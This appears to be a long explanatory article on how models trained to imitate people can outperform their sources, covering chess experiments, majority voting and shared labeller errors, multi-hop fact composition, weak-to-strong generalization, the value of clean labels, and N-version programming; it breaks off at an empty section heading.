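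To find where the improvement came from, the researchers also compared the weakest-trained model's low-temperature moves with those it would have made at a temperature of 1, using positions from 100 of its games. Stockfish estimated the model's chance of winning at 40.0% on average after the low-temperature moves and 37.8% after the others. A few positions contributed much more to this difference than the rest. This fits the way weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move. Different players blunder in different positions, so a blunder is seldom the most popular move.

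Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were not diverse enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random slips, but a 1500 does not play like a 2000 who does. Players rated 1500 share some gaps in understanding, and voting can't supply knowledge that most of the voters lack. To check this, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied most in games by players rated up to 1000 and least in games by players rated up to 1500.

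This is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and the positions that come up so often are mostly openings and endgames. Better players would also choose more similar moves because they find the good one more often. A limit on the network could also explain the ratings. None of the models got much beyond 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play from a list of moves. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

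### Scattered errors and shared ones

Simulated experts make the role of errors easier to study because researchers can decide exactly what each one gets wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a world of about 25,000 invented people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts such as where someone died. Because the names were fictional, the facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data of the language model they used, GPT-2. Each simulated expert had its own partly false version of the world and wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs, then tested it on the true facts.

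Abreu and colleagues describe three ways for a model to outdo its sources:

- Skill denoising removes errors by something like a vote, as in the chess experiment. The sources' errors must be uncorrelated.
- Skill selection draws each answer from the sources who know the subject. Those sources must write about it more than others do.
- Skill generalization combines what different sources know into an answer that none of them had. The facts must share a structure that the model can learn to reuse.

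In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and believed a false version of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was right about as often as a single expert.

A model can learn a lot from sources that are wrong four times in five. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true version, while the other 80 scatter over many false ones, so the true version gets the most votes even with far less than half the total. This couldn't happen with a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If each expert were right 20% of the time on such questions, a vote of 100 would almost always be wrong.

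Yes-or-no questions are common in practice, since many labelling jobs consist of them. Suppose that each labeller is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of an odd number $n$ of labellers is right with probability

$$M_n(p)=\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j},$$

where $p=0.7$. The majority of 5 labellers is right 83.7% of the time. The majority of 101 is wrong less than once in 50,000 questions.

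Now suppose that the labellers all share one false belief, which gives them the wrong answer to 10% of the questions. They are still right 70% of the time overall, so on the remaining questions they must be right $0.7/0.9$, or about 77.8%, of the time. If their errors on those questions are independent, the majority's accuracy over all the questions is

$$0.9\times M_n(0.7/0.9).$$

For 5 labellers this comes to about 83.1%, which is hard to distinguish from 83.7%. For 101 labellers it is 90%, and hiring more people won't raise it, because the vote has already removed practically every independent error and the errors that remain are shared.

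The shared errors also look like the best labels to a developer who judges quality by agreement. The 101 labellers vote 101 to 0 on questions that the false belief covers, and typically split about 79 to 22 on the others. A model that imitates them perfectly would therefore give the false answers a higher probability (100%) than the true ones (about 78%).

A majority vote usually preserves a false belief that more than half of people hold. If 55% of people hold it, a randomly chosen labeller is right 45% of the time on the questions it affects, while the majority vote of 101 labellers is right only about 16% of the time. In this case voting reduces accuracy, and so does low-temperature sampling from a model that imitates the labellers.

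Real training could in principle do better than a vote, for example if true answers were easier to learn than false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown with one correct and one wrong solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and all the possible wrong ones. Copying the frequencies in the data would have given 50%. When all the errors of a type followed one false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model did not favour the truth.

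The same pattern held in models with up to three billion parameters. Krestnikov also had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems by giving their most probable answers. Those trained with random errors solved 53%, compared with 36% for those trained with consistent errors. Random errors do less harm partly because they are spread across different wrong answers. The correct solution did have a slight advantage over one other false rule, which corrupted only a single step, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. These models are small and the subject is narrow, but the main result closely matches the labeller example. Training a model to imitate does little to remove a mistake that is regular enough for the model to predict.

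### Learning from whoever knows

Skill selection can help a model avoid some shared errors. Plain sampling can't achieve transcendence if every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but experts usually write more about their own fields, as lawyers do about law and doctors about medicine.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 40% on the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 65%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 80% of the medical ones, a model that samples plainly from the average will score

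$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.4=0.80.$$

It outdoes both of them without lowering the temperature. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that plain sampling can achieve this only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training data came from $a$. In words, each expert should tend to write more where that expert is better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer is better than the doctor at everything, mixing in the doctor's answers can only lower the score.

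Selection can also overcome a misconception that most people share. Suppose 90 of 100 people believe the same falsehood, and the ten who know better are specialists. If everyone writes one post about it, false posts outnumber true ones 90 to 10. If each specialist writes 20 posts instead, true posts outnumber false ones 200 to 90. But if each specialist writes only five, false posts are again the majority, 90 to 50. The result depends on how much each group writes, and people attached to a false belief may well write about it more than specialists do.

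Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their facts into 5,000 topics, giving experts different levels of knowledge of each, and varying how strongly the experts kept to topics they knew. The model's accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to those topics. It came close to perfect when they largely did so and there were enough experts, even though each knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The researchers take this as evidence that selection works where non-experts share misconceptions. But the experiment seems to have used the same random falsehoods as before, so it supports that claim less strongly than their argument does.

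### Combining facts from different people

Skill generalization is meant to work even when no source has the right answer, whereas denoising and selection need at least one that does. In the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider is head of government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. A model that has learned from both can answer if it can combine the two facts.

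Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to chain facts. It could memorise the answer to every two-step question it sees in training, which takes one entry per question. Or it could store the single facts and a rule for chaining them, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of space for the rule. Once there are enough two-step examples, the second solution is simpler, and it also works on combinations that weren't in training. So a learner that prefers simple solutions should end up with the rule.

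To test this, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's topic. They then asked two-step questions that crossed topics, which no expert could have answered. The model knew nearly all the single facts but got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that does not chain facts. There were 80,000 examples and only 54,500 facts, so by the researchers' count the rule was the simpler solution unless the rule itself added a large fixed amount of complexity. Ordinary training evidently does not reliably find the simplest solution.

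Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but what individual experts know limits the supply of these examples. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy only to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first, a method called chain of thought, raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into one of selection, because some expert knows each half.

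Other experiments found even less ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models answered questions about single facts with up to 97% accuracy, but they could almost never answer questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to pretraining, in nine formats. With the best format, accuracy on new two-step questions about those people reached 76%. For people who had never appeared in a combined fact, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with every format.

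That looks more like learning about particular people than learning a general rule for combining facts. The experiment with experts is a less strict test, because entities in its questions could have appeared in other two-step examples. This may be why the Llama model had some success. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related result for larger models, including GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

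The design of the network seems to be part of the problem. A standard transformer passes its input through its layers once, so it may recall the first fact too late to look up the next. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested both kinds on two-step questions whose middle link had never appeared in a two-step training example, and both answered almost none. The researchers then built three looped variants that feed the middle link into the second pass as if it were a word in the input. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When such models were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

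The newest large models do much better than these small ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9% and 34%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* estimates, from a less systematic test of 24 questions, that the model can do roughly four or five steps, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The writer suspects looping is responsible.

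Someone may have combined a few of these facts before, but both tests use original questions that the models are unlikely to have seen. So when a small model trained on an invented world fails at silent combination, that doesn't mean current systems can't do it. The large models have also had more kinds of training, and far more of it, so their success doesn't show how much of the skill came from imitation.

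### Whether pooling can produce new ideas

A sceptic can accept all the results about voting and still deny that the model has done anything original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that denoising gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised. The political scientist Henry Farrell builds on this concession in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, arguing that such models are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that equal or surpass human intelligence.

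Farrell sees these models as a way of organising human knowledge. He compares the chess result to Francis Galton's story of a fair where people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average was likely to be better than any one guess. Calculating that average requires no understanding of oxen. Farrell admits that the paper fits his existing views almost perfectly, so he asks readers to discount his enthusiasm.

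He is right about pure denoising. Under the theory, the model returns the answer its sources give most often, so if none of them gives the right answer, the model won't produce it at any temperature.

The chess models are harder for Farrell to explain. After the opening, most positions in the training games occur only once, so the model usually can't count what many players did in the same position. It has to estimate what players would do in a position none of them reached from what they did in similar ones. Zhang and colleagues recognise this gap between their theory and their experiment, and point to signs that the network represents similar positions in similar ways. So even their example of denoising depends on some generalization, although the moves are still ones that an ordinary player might choose.

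Skill generalization is a more direct challenge to Farrell's view. When the Llama model correctly named the ruler of the place where someone died, and no expert knew both where the person died and who ruled there, it gave an answer that none of its sources had. Farrell wrote when the chess paper was new, so he did not consider these experiments. He could reply that people supplied both facts and that anyone who knew them could have combined them in seconds. That is true of a trivia question, but combining facts can matter more elsewhere. Suppose a botanist reports that a plant contains a certain compound, and a doctor who has never heard of the plant reports that the compound lowers blood pressure. Combining the two reports gives a hypothesis that nobody held, and a person who combined them would get credit for an idea.

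The results support Farrell's view that imitation pools human knowledge, but pooling can yield more than the best of what individuals already believe. How much more is unclear. The silent combinations in controlled experiments are short and unreliable, and Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes leave out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that its sources lack even when combined. The best evidence for discovery comes from systems that learned from outcomes, such as AlphaGo Zero. The language models behind the recent mathematical results almost certainly trained on scores as well as text, so those results don't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

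Combining facts also spreads shared errors. If every source is wrong about Tesla's age at death, a model that combines facts flawlessly will name the wrong element. Suppose 10% of the facts in the training data are wrong in the same way everywhere, and one wrong fact makes any answer built on it wrong. Then a model that has learned the data perfectly will be right on 90% of single facts, about 81% of two-step questions and about 59% of five-step ones.

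## How a model can outdo a weaker supervisor, and which errors it inherits

A model trained on labels from a single weaker supervisor often becomes more accurate than that supervisor, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. This happens even though training rewards the model for reproducing every label, right or wrong. Voting can't explain the improvement, because it removes mistakes only when a model learns from many people who make different ones.

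The effect matters to AI developers because people may become unable to judge the work they are asked to rate. For example, a reviewer cannot reliably tell whether a million lines of intricate code are safe to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a stand-in for this problem by replacing the human supervisors with a small model that labeled data for a much stronger one.

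### A small model in place of people

Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. The small model is the supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. The large model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a measure of what the large model can do with good supervision.

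The student usually lands somewhere between the supervisor and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far up it gets:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

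In one of the experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that named 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student used DINO, a newer network that had learned from unlabelled images. It scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was $7.6/18.3$, or 41.5%. A smaller DINO student scored 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, which gave it a higher PGR of 57.8%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model.

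Burns and colleagues had reason to expect the student to do well, because a large pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge about most tasks, and the labels only have to indicate which task the developers want. A fluent French speaker who sees twenty translations marked by a manager with basic French will soon realise that the job is to mark translations, and can then do it better than the manager. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this idea with a mathematical model in which the student picks up the wanted task and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the supervisor never had. But the student's error has a floor that depends partly on the supervisor's errors.

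### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The results differed greatly between tasks.

On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny. The largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is discouraging because reward modelling is the closest of the three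 tasks to how developers train chatbots on human judgments.

Simple changes to the training helped, though none helped on every task. For chess, training a medium-sized model first and using it to supervise the next size up worked better. For reward modelling, first training the student on the chatbot conversations without preference labels helped. The largest improvement came on the language tasks, from adding a term to the objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

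The confidence method relies on the student being right when it disagrees with the label. If the student picked up a false belief in pretraining, the method will presumably strengthen it. Burns and colleagues found that the method could fail or do harm on datasets where larger models perform worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

Without the extra term, students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors along with the task.

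### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that real human supervision differs from their experiment in two main ways, both of which may make their results too optimistic.

The more important difference is that human errors may be easy for a strong model to imitate. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to copy them. One likely reason is that a small model's mistakes are odd, and the large model's pretraining had not taught it to predict them. Language models have already learned to predict human mistakes from their training text, so training on human labels may teach them to reproduce those mistakes.

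Burns and colleagues also ran a small artificial test of this idea. In one version, the supervisor's errors came from using only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce them perfectly. In another, the errors were random. The harder the errors were to imitate, the better the student did, though the confidence method could still help when the errors were easy to imitate.

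The other difference is that the student had probably seen similar questions, with good answers, during pretraining. A future model might have abilities that no human text displays, and these could be harder to bring out with poor labels. The DINO experiment is some evidence against this worry, since DINO had never seen a label for any image before then. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the whole analogy more directly by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models.

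### How a student filters out errors

With unlimited data and enough training, a student that can represent every label should copy its supervisor exactly. So if the student improves on the supervisor, something must have stopped it from learning some of the supervisor's errors.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a crude supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly, so it learns nothing more. The rule wrongly labels the review "It is incredible that anyone finished this tedious film" as positive. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences represents this review much like other complaints about tedious films, many of which the rule labels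 correctly because they contain "horrible". The student can't easily fit the one wrong label without getting the similar reviews wrong too, so it tends to correct the mistake. It can also label reviews that contain neither word.

Filtering works only if most mislabelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours. If a supervisor takes every sarcastic review literally, all the sarcastic reviews get the wrong label. A student model that recognises sarcasm can learn to reproduce those wrong labels without getting any other reviews wrong. So filtering, like voting, does little against a consistent misconception about a whole class of cases.

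A student can also learn to use evidence that its supervisor cannot. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed this in small neural networks trained on artificial data modelled on pictures. In their illustration, a dog's face is easy to recognise and its tail is hard. The supervisor recognises only faces, so it has to guess when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and from these the student can learn that tails also mean dogs. This works only if pictures with both are common. In experiments, when training continued until the student fitted all the supervisor's labels, its error ended up close to the supervisor's.

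Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express the same tension as a bound. Let $E_{\text{sup}}$ and $E_{\text{stu}}$ be the errors of supervisor and student, and let $D$ be how much their predictions differ. (All three use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) For some constant $C$,

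$$E_{\text{sup}}-C\sqrt{D}\;\le\;E_{\text{stu}}\;\le\;E_{\text{sup}}+C\sqrt{D}.$$

Training on the supervisor's labels makes $D$ smaller. As $D$ approaches zero, the student's error must approach the supervisor's, so a student that fits those labels too closely loses the chance to outperform the supervisor.

A shortage of data can help for the same reason. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear models in which the student has no more capacity than its supervisor. Whether the student improves depends only on how many examples the supervisor labels, and this number has to fall in a middle range. If the student is larger, either its size or the amount of data can limit what it learns, and whichever is scarcer determines how much of the supervisor's error it filters out.

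The improvement can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse simple two-layer networks and find conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

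Filtering out noise cannot recover knowledge that never reached the labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student in linear regression copies its teacher's precision on what the teacher has learned and filters out much of the noise in the rest. But whatever the teacher cannot represent immediately limits how well the student can do. The student may also discard things it could have learned, because the labels give them no weight. Oh and colleagues' student avoids this kind of limit only because the tails it needs to learn about appear alongside faces that the supervisor recognises.

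### Equally accurate supervisors, unequal students

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its student will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this precise for students that learn linearly, meaning that training on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the average of the students trained on each supervisor's labels separately. Many simple methods are linear in this sense, such as fitting a final linear layer on top of a frozen network.

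In the simplest case, the student finds the closest match to the labels among all the answers it is able to represent. The supervisor's error $e$ then splits into two parts, $e=e_{\parallel}+e_{\perp}$. The student can represent the first part and inherits all of it. It cannot represent the second, so it filters that out. If $\|\cdot\|^2$ stands for the average squared size, then

$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2.$$

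Here $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. So the student beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out, $\|e_{\perp}\|^2$, is larger than $A$.

Li and Cai give an example of two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the students' average errors are 3 and 6. With perfect labels, the student's error would be 2. Suppose one person scores essays harshly in the morning and generously in the afternoon, while another gives long essays too much credit. The student sees each essay's length but not when it was scored, so it can learn the bias towards length but not the one that depends on time of day.

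| World | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moody | 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| First | Favours length | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Second | Moody | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Second | Favours length | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

The supervisors' errors average 5 in both worlds, but the students' errors average 3 in the first and 6 in the second. In the first world, a developer who hired the more accurate supervisor would even end up with the worse student.

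More detailed knowledge of the supervisors' errors wouldn't necessarily help. Li and Cai prove that even if a developer knew how large each supervisor's errors were and how closely they overlapped, the student's error could still be anything from $A$ to $A$ plus the supervisors' whole error. This holds when the student's space of possible answers and the space outside it are both large enough. The developer would also need to know how the supervisors' errors relate to what the student can represent.

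It isn't clear how often this misleads developers in practice. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, but 0.34 when they had more structure. They cite work by Goel and colleagues in which gains depended on both accuracy and how well supervisor and student complemented each other. The theory covers squared error and linear learning, so it doesn't directly describe the full fine-tuning of a large language model.

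Still, a model trained on a large amount of human writing can represent many human mistakes, and according to the theory, a student inherits whichever of its supervisor's errors it can represent. Early stopping or a confidence term may reduce the damage, but a more capable student doesn't automatically filter out more errors.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

A developer with several supervisors can compare their answers without knowing which are right. Disagreements do contain information, but only about how the supervisors' errors differ. Write supervisor $j$'s answer as $g_j=f+e_j$, where $f$ is the truth. Subtracting one supervisor's answer from another's gives

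$$g_j-g_k=(f+e_j)-(f+e_k)=e_j-e_k.$$

Subtracting one supervisor's answer from the other's cancels out both the truth and any error they share. If three kitchen scales from the same factory weigh a bag of flour at 498, 500 and 502 grams, the bag may weigh 500 grams, or it may weigh 450 grams with every scale reading about 50 grams too high. The differences between the readings are the same in both cases, and weighing the bag a thousand more times on these scales won't show which weight is right.

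Li and Cai prove the general version. If you add any function $h$ to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the supervisors' answers stay the same. The students trained on those answers also stay the same, however many the developer trains. So no procedure that uses only the answers and the students can distinguish the two situations.

They build a small example in which this leads to bad decisions. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be three independent coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors answer

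$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v,$$

and the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12u-v$ in the other. In the first world, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25 and its student has an error of 4.25, so the training does harm. In the second world, supervisor 1 has an error of 11.25 and its student 8.25, so the training helps. The best mixture of supervisors also changes, from five parts of supervisor 1 and three of supervisor 2 to the reverse. But the developer sees exactly the same data in both worlds. Any rule for deciding whether to train on supervisor 1's labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

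The term $z$ in this example behaves like a shared blind spot, since both supervisors include it and the truth doesn't. It cancels in their difference, $g_1-g_2=4u+2v$, but remains in every weighted average because the weights add up to 1. Even the best average leaves the student with an error of 2, half of which comes from $z$. The supervisors would give the same answers if $z$ were part of the truth, so their answers alone can't show that it is an error.

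Some methods estimate each labeller's reliability from patterns of agreement by assuming that errors are independent in some sense. That assumption rules out shared errors in advance, and data without clean labels cannot confirm it. Li and Cai find that a version suited to their setting, with at least three supervisors, gives everything needed to choose the best mixture except one number, which no amount of unlabelled data can supply.

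A developer can learn a little more by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's labels. If the developer somehow knows that the student can represent the truth exactly, the average squared difference between the answers and the labels equals the error the student has filtered out. The developer still doesn't know how much error remains.

A held-out test doesn't solve the problem if the same supervisors label it. Suppose they all get the same 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong. A student that copies their labels perfectly scores 100%, while one that answers every case correctly scores only 95%. Burns and colleagues measured a related loss on their language tasks, where PGR was about 10 percentage points lower when they used the supervisor's labels instead of correct ones to decide when to stop training.

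### What clean labels cost

To detect an error that supervisors share, developers need clean labels, which are answers known to be correct and drawn from a source without the supervisors' errors. For kitchen scales, a certified 500-gram weight would do. For a model that reads scans, a biopsy result may do, but the opinion of another radiologist from the supervisors' training programme may not.

Individual clean labels can be quite inaccurate, because Li and Cai require only that the labels' errors average out to zero on every kind of case. A thermometer whose readings vary randomly around the true temperature can provide clean labels if someone takes enough readings, but a steadier one that always reads two degrees too high cannot.

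Choosing how to weight $m$ supervisors needs surprisingly few clean labels. With $n$ of them, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most

$$\frac{v^2\,(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ bounds the average squared size of the clean answers, measured from a reference guess if the developer has one. With nine supervisors and $v^2=1$, 800 clean labels bring the expected excess down to 0.01. The number depends on how many supervisors there are and not on how large the student is. Deciding whether the student beats its own labels can be cheap too, but halving the margin to be detected takes about four times as many labels.

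The best mixture still contains any error that all the supervisors share, as the coin example illustrates. To remove that error, developers would also have to train the student on clean labels, or use them to correct the student. This can take many more clean labels, because the student has to learn the missing part of the task from them. Even so, Li and Cai find that combining weak labels with a few clean ones can beat any method that uses the clean ones alone, if the task is complicated and the supervisors get most of it right.

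Experiments by Burns and colleagues also suggest that it helps to combine weak labels with correct ones. They used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a large model's internal features, and it averaged 72% accuracy on some of their language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model, even though its own answers still contained the supervisor's mistakes.

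Finding a rare blind spot by random sampling takes many clean labels. If a kind of case makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, $n$ randomly chosen clean labels miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a blind spot that affects one case in a thousand, the 800 labels that were enough to weight nine supervisors have about a 45% chance of containing no example. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 labels, or about 30,000 if the blind spot affects one case in ten thousand. Li and Cai's theory covers only labels drawn at random. Developers could find a rare problem much faster by looking for it, as the researchers who trained an attacker against KataGo did, but only if they have a way to search beyond the cases they would think of themselves.

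Clean labels may also be available only for easy cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models' average score across all difficulty levels rose, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before, or slightly worse. Large models often did well on the language tasks after learning only from easy examples, so the chess result isn't a general rule. But if people can check only the easy part of a job, a good result there is weak evidence about the rest.

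### Unfamiliar data and biased sources

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. People often have to judge less familiar material. For example, a radiologist used to one machine may misread scans from another.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, for a stronger student to learn from. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. A plausible reason is that the supervisor makes consistent mistakes on unfamiliar images rather than scattered ones, and a strong student can learn consistent mistakes.

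They also proposed a partial remedy, RAVEN, which uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, so that the student learns something about the task before it has to choose between them. In one test, the supervisors had learned from Indian medical exams and labelled questions from American ones. Across image classification, text classification and preference tasks, RAVEN improved on the best rival methods by 33% to 57%, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was.

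That result is useful when some supervisors handle new data better than others, but it offers much less protection against an error they all share. RAVEN begins by training the student on examples where every supervisor agrees, including those that every supervisor gets wrong in the same way. It also learns its weights from the supervisors' answers and the student's own predictions. If both contain the same mistake, nothing in this process will correct it.

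Another approach is to have the strong model revise the labels before it learns from them. In label refinement, developers show the model some weakly labelled examples, ask it for new answers, and then train it on those answers. They hope the model will infer the intended task from the examples without copying the mistakes in them.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that refinement cannot remove all the error. They treat a language model as a mixture of behaviours, such as different personas, and assume that the developers want to change how often each appears. The strong model is biased because its mixture is wrong, while the supervisor demonstrates the wanted behaviour but makes mistakes. Training on the supervisor's labels blends these two biases. In regression, more data can't reduce the remaining error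 below a certain bound, and one term in that bound is positive when the two biases point the same way. Refinement does better because the supervisor's examples shift the model towards the right behaviour, but the model generally still gives some weight to the wrong ones.

A small experiment fitted this account. Somerstep and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona, using labels from four weaker models. Training directly on these labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but transferred the persona only partly.

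A third procedure did well on both counts. It sorted the strong model's own outputs into groups, found the group most like the weak labels, and trained the model on that group. It used the weak labels only to choose the group, so their mistakes never became training answers. Somerstep and colleagues regard the full mathematical version as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also assumes that the strong model already contains an unbiased version of the wanted behaviour. If the strong model learned a misconception in pretraining that the supervisor also holds, the procedure will select outputs that contain it.

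## Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Clean labels have to come from a source that doesn't share the supervisors' errors. People who have never worked with the supervisors may still share them, because people can make the same mistake without ever meeting. The best measurements of how often this happens come from N-version programming, a method software engineers have used since the late 1970s. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the document that states what the program must do. The versions then run side by side, and the system acts on the answer that most of them give.

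Engineers took the idea from hardware, where a spare pump can take over when another wears out. A second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first, so a software spare has to be a different program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different outputs. Neither system would detect the problem if both programs made the same mistake.

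### What independence would promise

Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a million. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails on about three inputs in a million.

Three ordinary programs would then make one excellent program. Knight and Leveson mention a bold suggestion based on calculations like this, that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and buyers could get their versions by mail order from hobbyists.

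These calculations require the failures to be independent, but a project manager can only arrange for the teams to work independently. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complained that engineers used the same word for both when they said that "independent" development would create "independent" versions that fail "independently", as if each step followed from the one before.

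### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

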